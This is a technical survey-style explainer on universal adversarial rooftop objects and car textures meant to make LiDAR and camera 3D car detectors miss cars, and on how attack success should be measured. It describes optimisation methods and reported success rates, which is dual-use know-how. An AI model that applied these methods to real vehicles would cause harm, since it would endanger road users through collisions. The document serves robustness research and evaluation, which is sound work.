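# Universal adversarial objects against 3D car detection and the problem of varied viewpoints

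## 3D car detectors and the objects designed to fool them

A 3D car detector is a neural network that finds nearby cars in a vehicle's sensor data and places a three-dimensional box around each one. The software that steers and brakes a self-driving car relies on these boxes, so it effectively treats a car without a box as empty road. An adversarial object is a shape or texture optimised to make a detection network err when the object is in view. Researchers have designed such objects to sit on a car's roof or cover its bodywork so that detectors miss the car, known as the host car. The most ambitious goal is a universal object, a single fixed object that works across many scenes, including scenes not used to design it.

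Varied viewpoints make it hard for an object to fool a 3D car detector. A passing sensor records the car carrying the object from behind, from the side and from ahead, at five metres and at fifty, while the object's shape and colours stay the same. An object's success also depends on the detector being tested and the rule for counting a car as missed.

### What goes in and what comes out

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in space, and together these points form a point cloud. The positions are accurate but sparse. Points thin out with distance because the beams leave the sensor at fixed angles and fewer of them hit distant objects than near ones, as Shi, Wang and Li note in *PointRCNN* (2018). A camera image is dense and records colour and texture, but it doesn't measure depth directly. Some detectors use only point clouds,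 some only images, and some both.

3D car detectors all produce output in much the same form. *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a box by the three coordinates of its centre, its height, width and length, and a heading angle. The box covers the whole car even when part of it is out of view, so the network has to infer the hidden part from the visible part. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1.

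### The main detector families

Pillar and voxel detectors first divide space into regular cells. *PointPillars* (2018), by Lang, Vora and colleagues, divides the ground into 16-centimetre squares and groups all the points above each square into a vertical column, or pillar. A small network summarises each pillar as a list of numbers. These lists are placed back on the grid to form a top-down "pseudo-image" that an ordinary image-detection network can process. The detector then places car-sized template boxes across the grid in two orientations and outputs a class probability for each box, along with corrections to its position, size and heading. Voxel detectors such as VoxelNet differ mainly in also dividing the columns by height.

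Point-based detectors work directly on the LiDAR points, without a grid. PointRCNN samples 16,384 points from the scene, classifies each as foreground or background, and uses each foreground point to propose a box for the object it belongs to. A car with 200 sampled points therefore starts with 200 proposals. A second stage enlarges each surviving proposal by a metre in each dimension to include context, then processes the points inside it again, so points from an object just above the roof can count as evidence about the car. Most LiDAR detectors are still either voxel-based or point-based, according to the overview in *ZFusion* (2025), a paper on combining cameras with radar.

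Cascaded camera-LiDAR detectors use the sensors one after the other. In Frustum PointNets, an image network first draws a 2D box around the car in the photograph. Extending that box away from the camera gives a frustum, a truncated pyramid of space in which the car must lie. A second network picks out the car's LiDAR points within the frustum, and a third fits a 3D box to them. If the image network misses the car, the LiDAR stage never searches for it.

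Fusion detectors combine LiDAR and camera data inside one network. *EPNet* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image, reads the image features at that spot and attaches them to the point. The network learns a weight for each point's image features, so a badly lit patch of the image counts for less. The rest of EPNet works much like PointRCNN, with proposals generated from every foreground point.

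Multi-camera detectors do not use LiDAR. The standard example is *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang et al., 2022), which lays a grid over the ground around the vehicle. For each cell, it projects points at several heights into the camera images and collects the image features found there. The network predicts boxes from the resulting bird's-eye-view (BEV) map. It also reuses map features from earlier frames, which helps it detect heavily occluded cars. A texture on the host car therefore has to counteract evidence from previous frames as well as the current images.

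### From many proposals to one box

Nearly all of these networks produce far more boxes than there are cars. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap by dividing the space they share by the space they cover together. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, viewed from above, and the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. If the error were half a metre, the IoU would be 7/9, or about 0.78.

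PointPillars deletes boxes that overlap a more confident one by an IoU above 0.5. EPNet takes its 8,000 most confident boxes, removes overlapping ones at an IoU threshold of 0.8, and passes 64 on for refinement. PointRCNN also starts with a threshold of 0.8 and keeps at most 100 proposals. After refining them, it applies a threshold of 0.01, because two real cars do not occupy the same ground. BEVFormer does not need to remove overlapping boxes. Like the line of image detectors it follows, it uses a limited set of learned queries that each yield one candidate, and it is trained to assign one query to each object.

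Suppression removes the second-best box only because the best one is present. If an adversarial object lowers the confidence of the best box alone, the second-best box survives and the detector still finds the car. To hide the car, the object has to lower the confidence of every adequate proposal at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a different obstacle in Frustum PointNets, which assumes that each frustum contains exactly one object and outputs one box for it. An attack on the LiDAR stage alone therefore has to overcome the detector's assumption that a car is there.

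### Recall and average precision

Researchers score a detector by matching its boxes to the true ones. For cars, the usual requirement is an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7. A box that sat a metre too far forward would fail at that threshold but pass at 0.5, so a "missed" car can be one that the detector found but placed badly. The choice of threshold can make a large difference. With 50 proposals per scene, PointRCNN's first stage covered 96% of moderately difficult cars at an IoU of 0.5 and only 40% at 0.7.

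Recall is the share of true cars that have a matching box, and precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a true car. Average precision (AP) combines the two by adding boxes from most to least confident and averaging the precision over rising levels of recall.

Suppose a scene has four cars, and the detector outputs three correct boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a false one at 0.6. Recall is 75% because three of the four cars are detected. Going through the boxes from most to least confident, precision is 100% at the first and second cars. It is 75% at the third, since three of the four boxes so far are correct. The fourth car is never detected, so it counts as zero. The average of 100, 100, 75 and 0 gives an AP of about 69%.

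If the detector also produces a second false box, with a confidence of 0.85, it still finds the same three cars and recall stays at 75%, but the precisions become 100, 67, 60 and 0, and AP drops to 57%. A fall in AP after someone adds an adversarial object can therefore come from missing cars, extra false boxes or both. The attack success rate is a separate measure, defined as the share of previously detected cars that go missing.

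### Recorded streets and simulated ones

KITTI is the older of the two real-world driving datasets used often in this research. It has 7,481 training frames and 7,518 test frames, each with LiDAR and camera data. The test labels are not public, so researchers commonly split the training frames into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. KITTI grades objects as easy, moderate or hard according to their size in the image, how much other objects block them and how much the image edge cuts them off. It labels only objects visible in the forward camera image, as Lang and colleagues explain, so KITTI results do not measure how well a detector finds cars beside or behind the sensor vehicle.

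The nuScenes dataset covers all 360 degrees around the car. Li and colleagues describe it as having 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, six cameras and 1.4 million labelled boxes in ten categories. Unlike KITTI, nuScenes matches a prediction to a true box if their centres are close enough together on the ground, whatever their IoU. A box with a poor heading or size can still count, so AP scores from the two datasets are not on the same scale.

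Researchers who use recorded driving data have to add the adversarial object to the images or point clouds afterwards, because it wasn't there during the recording. With CARLA, a driving simulator, they can instead generate the same scene from any position, with or without the host car. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, used CARLA to make 2,500 samples for designing a car texture and 500 for testing it, all in the nuScenes format. They found that detectors trained on real photographs did much worse on the simulated ones even before any attack, so they briefly trained the detectors further on another 500 simulated samples. This was reasonable, but it means the detectors in the simulated tests were not quite the ones their developers released.

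In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that neither KITTI nor CARLA fully reproduces heavy rain or fog. Only 15 of the 48 studies included any real-world testing.

### Altered data and physical objects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, to make a network's output badly wrong. The earliest examples were photographs with small changes to their pixels. Later attacks added, removed or shifted individual points in point clouds.

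Edits to a point cloud can show that a network is fragile, but they may not be possible in the real world. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) note in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that a LiDAR could never record some of these altered point clouds, because its beams travel only at certain angles. The designer of a physical object controls its shape and colours, but the sensor's geometry determines which points or pixels result. If the sensor moves two metres to the left, the same object produces different data. The designer therefore has to choose one object for all frames, whereas edits to a point cloud can be different in each frame.

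The word "physical" can describe attacks tested only in simulation. Tu et al. and Abdelfattah et al. computed what a LiDAR or camera would record if their objects were on the cars, and added the result to KITTI scenes. Lyu et al. also printed their texture and stuck it to a full-size Audi.

Studies also differ in what the designer knows about the detector. In a white-box setting, the designer has access to the detector's internals and can calculate how each small change to the object would alter the output. In a black-box setting, the designer has no such access, but studies use the term in two ways. Tu and colleagues use it to mean that the designer can query the detector and observe its outputs. They needed this approach for PIXOR, a voxel detector that records only whether each cell is occupied. Because they could not calculate how a small movement of a point would affect PIXOR's output,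 they evolved candidate shapes by trial and selection. Lyu and colleagues use the term for detectors that played no part in the design. They measured transfer by optimising a texture against one version of BEVFormer and testing it on other models, though they still assumed that the target builds a BEV map. Khan and colleagues use a third term, gray-box, for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its trained weights.

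### Hiding the object, hiding the car, and spoofing

Laser spoofing has similar aims, but the attacker points a device at the LiDAR and injects false returns, adding points to the point cloud where no surface exists. Khan and colleagues found this to be the most frequent attack on LiDAR in their review. Spoofing needs active equipment, and Tu and colleagues add that it is difficult to keep the false points consistent while the sensor moves. An adversarial object emits nothing and needs no aiming, and its effect comes from its shape and surface.

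Some adversarial objects hide only themselves. LidarAdv, an earlier method that Tu and colleagues discuss, produces objects that a detector misses or mislabels, for instance as a pedestrian, so the danger is a collision with the object.

Hiding a host car is harder, because most of the car's own points and pixels remain in the data and the object has to outweigh them. Tu and colleagues, who made the first universal rooftop object, chose the roof because other vehicles seldom block the view of it and because drivers carry furniture and canoes there. A texture over the whole body instead leaves the car's shape unchanged and replaces most of the surface that a camera records.

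## What makes an adversarial object universal

A universal object is one fixed design used in many scenes. Designing a new object for each scene is easier, because the designer knows what the sensor will record.

Let $M$ stand for the object's shape or texture and $s$ for a scene, meaning the street, the host car, the sensor's position and the light. The loss $L(M, s)$ is a number that falls as the detector becomes less confident that the host car is there. The per-scene problem is to find the object with the lowest loss in one known scene:

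$$M_s = \arg\min_{M} L(M, s)$$

The designer of a universal object has to settle on $M$ before knowing the scene, and so looks for the lowest average loss over a distribution of scenes, $D$:

$$M^{*} = \arg\min_{M} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[L(M, s)]$$

Nobody can average over every street, so in practice the designer takes $N$ recorded scenes and minimises the average over those:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(M, s_i)$$

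In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the LiDAR problem in much the same way, as a sum over scenes, but also require the shape to be physically feasible.

A universal object cannot have a lower average loss than the best per-scene objects, because a per-scene designer can always reuse $M^{*}$. Some methods solve both problems in turn. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes road posters that make camera-based detectors report objects that aren't there. Its method first trains a generator to produce universal posters, then adjusts a poster to strengthen its effect in a given scene. Success after the adjustment is a per-scene result and is only weak evidence that the poster would work on other streets.

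A low loss on the $N$ design scenes is not enough either, since the object may exploit something peculiar to them. The test of universality therefore uses held-out scenes from the same distribution and asks how often the detector misses the car:

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}(\text{car missed with } M \text{ in place}) \geq 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure rate that the researcher will tolerate, and the field has no agreed value for it. Tu and colleagues use "universal" for an object that hid about 80% of host cars, while Abdelfattah and colleagues use it for objects that hid slightly more than half. Abdelfattah's group had already used the word in the title of *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021).

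### The idea's origin in image classification

The definition of "universal" comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They looked for a single faint pattern that, when added to photographs, would change a classifier's label for most of them. The pattern had to stay below a set size and change the label with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.

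Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest addition to the pattern that would change the label, adds it, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats the pass until the pattern fools enough of the images.

Using 10,000 design images, the group made patterns that changed no pixel value by more than 10, where the largest pixel value in an average image is about 250. They then tried the patterns on 50,000 other images. For the network CaffeNet, the pattern changed 93.1% of labels in the design set and 93.3% in the held-out set. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 80.8% and 78.9%. The small gaps show that the patterns had not merely adapted to the design images. The number of design images still mattered, since a GoogLeNet pattern made from only 500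 changed the labels of just over 30% of the held-out images.

As a control, the group also tested random patterns of the same size as the optimised one. These fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, compared with 85% for the optimised pattern. To explain the difference, they computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images and found that these perturbations pointed in related directions. A random pattern built from the 100 most important of those directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. The classifier evidently had the same weaknesses across many different images, and a universal pattern can exploit them.

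The same definition applies to adversarial objects, but it is harder to meet. A pattern adds the same numbers to the same pixels in every photograph, whereas the data an object produces depend on where the sensor is.

### The same average, different worst cases

Averages can hide large differences between viewpoints. Suppose a researcher tests two objects on equal numbers of cars at four distances and records the share of cars that the detector misses.

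| Distance to host car | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 60% | 0% |
| 15 m | 60% | 70% |
| 25 m | 60% | 80% |
| 35 m | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Worst distance | 60% | 0% |

Both objects are equally universal by the average, but object B never works at 5 metres. B's average also depends on how far away the test cars are. If half the cars stood at 5 metres and the rest were spread evenly over the other distances, B's average would drop to 40% while A's stayed at 60%.

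Object A hides 60% of cars at every distance, but they may not be the same cars from one distance to the next. The share that stays hidden throughout an approach could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%, and a researcher would have to track individual cars to measure it.

A designer who cares about the worst case can change the optimisation problem. Instead of the average, the designer minimises the largest loss over $K$ groups of scenes, such as distance bands:

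$$\min_{M} \; \max_{i = 1, \dots, K} \; L_i(M)$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, developed a method for problems of this form. It gives each group a weight, then alternates between improving the perturbation under the current weights and shifting weight towards the groups where the loss is still high. A penalty keeps the weights closer to equal. A very large penalty reduces the method to ordinary averaging, while removing the penalty makes it optimize only for the worst group. The designer can also see from the final weights which groups were hardest to attack.

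On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Wang and colleagues report average improvements of 9% to 35% over the standard attack they used for comparison. They did not test physical objects, for which the worst single scene can be a poor measure. If a lorry blocks the view of a car's roof, every rooftop object fails in that scene, whether it is good or useless. Worst-case figures are more informative for groups of scenes, such as all cars within 10 metres.

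### Universal over what?

A claim that an adversarial object is universal is incomplete without a list of the conditions that varied. For an object on a car, these can be the background, the host car, the viewpoint, the lighting, the sensor and the detector. An object can be universal over some of these but not others.

Tu and colleagues varied the background, the host car and the viewpoint. They designed their rooftop shapes on 6,864 cars from the KITTI training data and tested them on 6,544 others from the same dataset, excluding cars with fewer than ten LiDAR points. The simulated laser beams followed the pattern of one sensor, the Velodyne HDL-64E, so the tests don't show whether the shapes work with other sensors. Cheng and colleagues designed objects on KITTI but tested them on scenes from a different source, the CARLA simulator.

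Transfer to other detectors is separate from universality over scenes, and it can be poor even when universality over scenes is good. One of Tu and colleagues' shapes hid 77% of cars from PIXOR, the detector they designed it for. It hid 54% from a second copy of PIXOR trained from a different random starting point, and 8% from PointPillars. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a milder drop for photographs. Their GoogLeNet pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 79% of held-out images and five other networks on 39% to 46%. They called patterns that carry over to both new images and new networks "doubly universal".

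Wang and colleagues show that the same formula describes an attack on many detectors, on many inputs or under many transformations such as rotation, with only the meaning of the index $i$ changing, so it's understandable that people conflate the three. Wang and colleagues still treat them as separate problems, as does *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023), which builds on their work. In practice, the problems differ in what the attack's designer can sample, since the designer can collect more street scenes but may never have access to a company's private detector.

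### One texture for many detectors

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, use "universal" mainly to mean that an attack transfers across models. They aim for a single car texture that fools many detectors, including ones they did not design it against, as well as networks built for other visual tasks.

The obvious approach is to add up the losses from several detectors. Liu and colleagues argue that this works badly because the detectors pull the texture in conflicting directions. One might become less confident if a patch on the door gets darker, another if it gets lighter, and the two effects cancel. Their remedy has three parts:

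- They choose detectors that respond differently to changes in the texture, since near-duplicates add little. Four detectors worked better than two, but a fifth brought almost no improvement.
- They divide the texture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and, within each patch, separate the detectors' preferred changes into independent directions of equal strength before combining them. Without the division into patches, success against the four design detectors was 63%, compared with 77% for the full method.
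- They give more weight to detectors that the texture has not yet fooled, much as Wang and colleagues shift weight towards the hardest groups.

Liu and colleagues used 60 locations in CARLA to design the texture and 20 to test it, each under four lighting conditions, with the camera 5 to 40 metres away, at six viewing heights and in 36 directions around the car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. The texture succeeded in 82% of cases against other detectors based on convolutional networks and in 80% against those based on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Side views remained the hardest, although performance dropped less there than with earlier methods.

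Extending the texture to another task weakened its attack on a detector it wasn't designed against. Liu and colleagues compared a texture designed against two detectors with one designed against a detector and KNet, a segmentation network that labels every pixel. KNet's overlap with the true outline of the car was 71% with the first texture and 38% with the second. But the average precision (AP) of Cascade R-CNN, a detector used for neither texture, rose from 22% with the first to 29% with the second.

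All the detectors in the study draw two-dimensional boxes on single images. None locates cars in three dimensions or combines views from several cameras, so further tests are needed to show whether the breadth that Liu and colleagues demonstrate extends to 3D detectors. "Universal" in their title also means something different from "universal" in Tu and colleagues' paper, and an object can be universal in one sense without being universal in the other.

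### The dispute over LidarAdv

Robustness to placement errors can also be mistaken for universality. A robust object still works if someone straps it to a roof a few centimetres off centre or slightly askew. The designer can achieve this by optimising the object's average effect over sampled placements, a technique known as expectation over transformation, but those placements may all be in the same street. The first disagreement about universal LiDAR objects was over this distinction.

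Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced LidarAdv, the method for making objects that hide only themselves. They inserted a simulated cube into a scan of a real road, computed where the laser beams would hit it, and removed the background points behind it. They then moved the corners of the cube's surface mesh to lower the confidence of the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform, while penalizing large or jagged changes. Apollo counts the points in each cell of a grid, and because these counts are whole numbers, a tiny change of shape often has no measurable effect. Cao and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of the counts while designing the objects, then tested the finished objects on Apollo itself.

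In the paper's main comparison, objects 50 centimetres across escaped detection in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation, or 71%. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers used the same object in all 45 combinations or redesigned it for each one. The 71% measures universality across poses only if the object stayed the same; otherwise it is the success rate for objects designed for individual scenes.

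In a less ambiguous experiment, Cao and colleagues optimised one object for nine positions at once and called it universal. The positions formed a three-by-three grid, about a metre across if its coordinates are in centimetres like the paper's other distances. The object escaped detection at all nine. When tested at positions they were not optimised for, robust objects of this kind succeeded in 96 of 100 trials at distances up to 50 centimetres and in 91 of 100 at 50 to 100 centimetres.

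Tu and colleagues write in their introduction that the object designed by Cao and colleagues is not universal and may not be reusable in other scenes, because it was designed for "a few specific frames". Later in the paper they put the number at one frame. They contrast this with their own use of thousands of cars.

Cao and colleagues can fairly claim universality over position, because they tested one fixed object in places it was not designed for. But the range is narrow. Moving the object half a metre changes which beams strike it, but the road behind it stays almost the same, and no host car is involved. Tu and colleagues are right that such results don't establish universality over streets, but their phrase "one frame" leaves out the nine positions. Neither group tested the object across many streets to see whether it would fail. The nearest evidence is a drive past a 3D-printed copy,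 which Apollo also failed to detect, but that was a single real setting.

The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides the work differently, classing Cao and colleagues' gradient-based method as "data-agnostic" and their trial-and-selection method as "data-specific". That split doesn't settle whether an object is universal, because the two methods differ in how much access the designer has to the detector, and a designer could use either on one scene or on thousands.

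Tu and colleagues' data support the claim that the object hides most small cars in KITTI-like scenes from some detectors when it sits at the centre of the roof. Their conclusion that an attacker could place it on "any vehicle" without knowing the scene is broader than this evidence supports.

### Hard cases

A texture that fits only one car model can still be universal over streets, viewpoints and lighting, which may be enough for someone who plans to use a particular car. Liu and colleagues designed their texture for one SUV, then remapped it onto a sports car and a minibus without optimising it again. They show pictures in which it still worked but give no success rate for the other vehicles, so the evidence that it is universal over car shapes is weak.

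An object that always sits in the same pose on a car's roof is still seen from varied viewpoints, because its pose is constant only relative to the car. Tu and colleagues kept the mounting constant, but their host cars stood at many distances and faced many directions, so the sensor recorded the object from many sides. Cheng and colleagues' formula reflects this distinction by using a symbol, $t$, for the object's position and orientation, separate from the scenes in the sum. Universality over scenes therefore does not guarantee that the object will still work if it slips or turns on the roof.

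An object that never works at close range is universal on average but not in the worst case. Tu and colleagues found such a gap with PointRCNN, where the success rate was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance, averaging only 32% overall. How much a gap matters depends on its distance from the sensor. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop within 5 metres, so an object that fails only at that distance could still cause a collision, whereas one that fails at 30 metres gives the vehicle time to brake. A claim of universality should therefore state the distances to which it applies.

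Even a plain sphere could count as universal, because the formula for held-out success requires only that a fixed object make a detector miss enough cars, not that the object be optimised. If an optimised object hides 60% of cars and a sphere of the same size hides 15%, the design adds 45 percentage points and the rest comes from having something on the roof. Against the detector PV-RCNN, Cheng and colleagues' plain sphere even impaired detection more than an object they had optimised with Tu and colleagues' method. A claim that an adversarial object is universal therefore needs a control object tested on the same held-out scenes, just as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed random patterns.

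## How the effect on detection is measured

Researchers usually report the effect of an adversarial object as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), but they don't all calculate it the same way. A hypothetical test of 1,000 cars shows how much the choice of calculation matters. The detector finds 900 of the cars when their roofs are bare, 700 with a plain sphere on every roof, and 450 with an optimised object instead.

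### Different rates from the same counts

Tu and colleagues calculate the share of cars that the detector finds without the object but misses with it. In the invented test, this raw rate is (900 − 450) / 900, or 50%. Abdelfattah and colleagues use the same measure, as do Lyu and colleagues in their tests on a real car.

The calculation assumes that no new cars become detectable when the object is added. If the object revealed 20 of the 100 cars that the detector missed at first, the total of 450 would include those 20. The detector would then have lost 470 of the original 900, or 52%. Only a record for each car can rule this out. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists a measure that needs only the totals, the percentage decrease in correctly detected objects, which is 50% in both cases.

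Some definitions use a different denominator. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), another survey, divides successes by all samples. For the 1,000 cars, the rate is 45% if only newly missed cars count as successes, and 55% if the 100 cars that the detector never found also count.

Other papers define success differently. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) studies attacks that make a detector give an object a particular false label, such as "sofa" for a monitor. An attack succeeds if the false label appears in a box with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.3. Under this rule, an attack that only made a car undetectable would fail.

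### Subtracting the effect of a control object

The sphere makes the detector miss 200 of the 900 cars, a control rate of 22%. Subtracting this from the raw rate leaves 28 percentage points, or 250 cars, due to optimisation. Both rates rest on the assumption that no new cars become detectable.

The excess is a net figure, because the sphere and the optimised object may hide different cars. If the sphere hides 200 cars and the optimised object hides 450, the excess is 250. The optimised object may hide all 200 cars that the sphere hides and 250 others, or it may hide 450 cars that the sphere doesn't hide.

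Tu and colleagues' tests with furniture and sports equipment show why the subtraction matters. They placed ordinary objects on the roofs of simulated cars, then tested versions optimised by moving surface points by at most 3 centimetres. The ordinary objects hid 14% to 27% of cars from the detector PIXOR. An optimised chair hid 23.3%, the same share as an ordinary couch. The ordinary chair hid 14.1%, so optimisation added only 9 percentage points for the chair, compared with 45 for the couch.

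Even these differences may not come entirely from shape. Tu and colleagues also let the optimisation turn each object freely and slide it by up to 10 centimetres, so part of the gain could come from the direction the couch faced. A stricter control would be an ordinary couch in the same position as the optimised one and facing the same way.

The control should also match the object's size. Abdelfattah and colleagues started with a sphere 80 centimetres across and used a grey sphere as their control. For their attack on EPNet, they let the optimised object grow to 120 centimetres in length and width. If the control stayed at the starting size, as their description suggests, some of the measured difference could be due to the object's larger size. Cheng and colleagues found that PointPillars was especially sensitive to object size. In their CARLA tests, a plain sphere also degraded two of the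 five detectors more than any optimised object did.

Ordinary paint is only a partial control for a texture that covers the whole car. It shows how well the detector finds that car model, but not how any bold pattern would affect detection. Lyu and colleagues' main comparison includes normal paint and six designs that other researchers optimised, five of them against two-dimensional detectors. A random pattern with colours and contrast similar to the texture's would be a closer equivalent of the plain sphere.

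### Average precision can fall while cars are still found

Cheng and colleagues use the term "attack success rate" for the relative fall in average precision (AP):

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{p_o - p_a}{p_o}$$

Here $p_o$ is the AP before the object is added and $p_a$ is the AP afterwards. AP also penalises false boxes, so this rate can rise even if the detector misses no cars.

In the invented test, the detector starts with 900 correct boxes and no false ones. Precision is then 100% up to a recall of 90% and zero beyond it, so the AP is 90%. The table compares three objects that affect the detector in different ways.

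| Effect of the object | Cars matched | False boxes | Missed per car | AP | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 450 cars | 450 | 0 | 50% | 45% | 45 points | 50% |
| Adds a false box for each detected car | 900 | 900 | 0% | 45% | 45 points | 50% |
| Shifts 450 boxes too far to match | 450 | 450 | 50% | 22.5% | 67.5 points | 75% |

The table assumes that the false boxes have the same spread of confidence scores as the correct ones. Half the boxes are therefore wrong at every level of confidence, which halves the AP. A shifted box lowers the AP in two ways, because it leaves a car unmatched and also counts as a false box.

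An object can score 50% on Cheng and colleagues' measure whether it hides half the cars or none of them. The highest-scoring object shifts the detector's boxes, but the detector still places a box near every car it found before. A self-driving vehicle would probably brake for many of those boxes.

Abdelfattah and colleagues report both AP and the per-car rate, and they suspected that false boxes explained part of the fall in AP. Their object hid 63% of cars from EPNet, while AP at moderate difficulty fell from 89% to 26%. If missed cars were the only cause, AP should have fallen to about 33% (37% of 89%). This is only a rough check, because the 63% isn't limited to cars of moderate difficulty. Lower confidence in the remaining correct boxes could also have reduced AP, by ranking them below false boxes that were already there.

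An absolute drop in AP is meaningful only alongside the starting AP, because a fall of 45 points halves an AP of 90% but removes three quarters of an AP of 60%.

AP also depends on how many cars carry the object, because it covers every car in the scene. If only a quarter of the cars in the invented test carried the hiding object, AP would fall from 90% to about 79%, even though the object still hid half of the cars carrying it. Abdelfattah and colleagues avoided this problem by putting their object on every car. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* avoids it by scoring only the object under attack.

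Papers also use the term "mean AP" differently. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) uses "AP" for a score at one IoU threshold and "mean AP" for a score that combines several. Cheng and colleagues use "mean AP" for a score that covers only cars, at a single threshold of 0.7.

### When a misplaced box counts as a miss

A threshold of 0.7 leaves little room for error. If a box has the right size but sits a distance $d$ too far forward on a car of length $L$, its IoU seen from above is

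$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{L - d}{L + d}$$

Solving this for a threshold $\tau$ gives the largest permitted shift:

$$d_{\max} = L\,\frac{1 - \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

For a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, a threshold of 0.7 permits a shift of 71 centimetres lengthwise or 35 centimetres sideways. A threshold of 0.5 permits shifts of 133 and 67 centimetres.

Suppose that 150 of the 450 cars missed with the optimised object have a box one metre too far forward, as do 120 of the 200 cars missed with the sphere. At a threshold of 0.5, these boxes count as detections, although the detector's output is the same. If the clean total stays at 900, the detector finds 600 cars with the optimised object and 820 with the sphere. The raw rate drops from 50% to 33%, the control rate from 22% to 9%, and the excess from 28 points to 24.

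Tu and colleagues therefore also plot recall against the IoU threshold, as do Abdelfattah and colleagues in later work. If recall is low even at loose thresholds, most of the missed cars have no usable box. If recall is high at loose thresholds but drops sharply near 0.7, the adversarial object has mainly displaced or resized the boxes. Abdelfattah and colleagues saw high recall at loose thresholds with Frustum PointNets, which assumes that every frustum contains a car.

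The result also depends on whether overlap is measured in two dimensions or three. Overlap measured from above ignores height. If a car is 1.5 metres tall and the predicted box is half a metre too far forward and 30 centimetres too tall, the IoU is 0.78 from above, which passes at 0.7, but 0.66 in three dimensions, which fails. A rooftop object could easily cause an error in height, and this may be one reason why one of Cheng and colleagues' objects scored 24% against PointPillars from above and 44% in three dimensions. Tu and colleagues scored boxes only from above.

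Lyu and colleagues use two rules for matching predicted boxes to cars. In simulation they report AP under the nuScenes rule, which compares only the centres of the boxes. For the real car they report the per-car rate at an IoU of 0.5. For a car twice as long as it is wide, a box with the right centre and size but turned by 90 degrees would match under the first rule but not the second, because its IoU is only 0.33. Any gap between the two sets of results therefore reflects both the move from simulation to the street and the change of measure.

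A per-car rate also depends on the confidence cut-off, the minimum score a box needs to count as a detection. If an object lowers a car's confidence score from 0.8 to 0.4, the car counts as missed at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.3. Tu and colleagues' definition of a detected car gives an IoU threshold but no confidence cut-off. In their simulated driving scenarios, Cheng and colleagues count boxes with a confidence above 0.4.

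### From one average to a grid of viewpoints

The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates at different viewpoints. If $r_c$ is the rate in one cell of a grid of distances and angles, and $n_c$ is the number of cars in that cell that the detector finds without the object, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\, r_c}{\sum_c n_c}$$

The next table divides the invented test into six cells, and the dataset determines how much weight each cell gets. "End-on" means a view from roughly ahead or behind. The figures in the last two columns are shares of the cars that the detector found when the adversarial object was absent.

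| Distance and angle | Cars | Found clean | Missed with sphere | Missed with optimised object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m, end-on | 100 | 100 | 3 (3%) | 5 (5%) |
| Under 10 m, side-on | 20 | 20 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 10–30 m, end-on | 450 | 430 | 80 (19%) | 215 (50%) |
| 10–30 m, side-on | 80 | 70 | 12 (17%) | 20 (29%) |
| 30–50 m, end-on | 300 | 250 | 90 (36%) | 190 (76%) |
| 30–50 m, side-on | 50 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 (67%) |
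| All | 1,000 | 900 | 200 (22%) | 450 (50%) |

More than three quarters of the cars detected without the object are end-on and at least 10 metres away, so the two cells for those cars largely determine the 50% average. If every cell counted equally, the average would be 38%. The object hardly works within 10 metres, which is not apparent from either average.

Tu and colleagues included only cars with at least ten points, which helped them locate the roof but also changed the mix of cars being measured. Cheng and colleagues applied almost the same rule and excluded about 10% of the labelled cars in KITTI. Most of the excluded cars are probably distant or heavily blocked from view, so the published averages include few of the viewpoints that are hardest for the detector.

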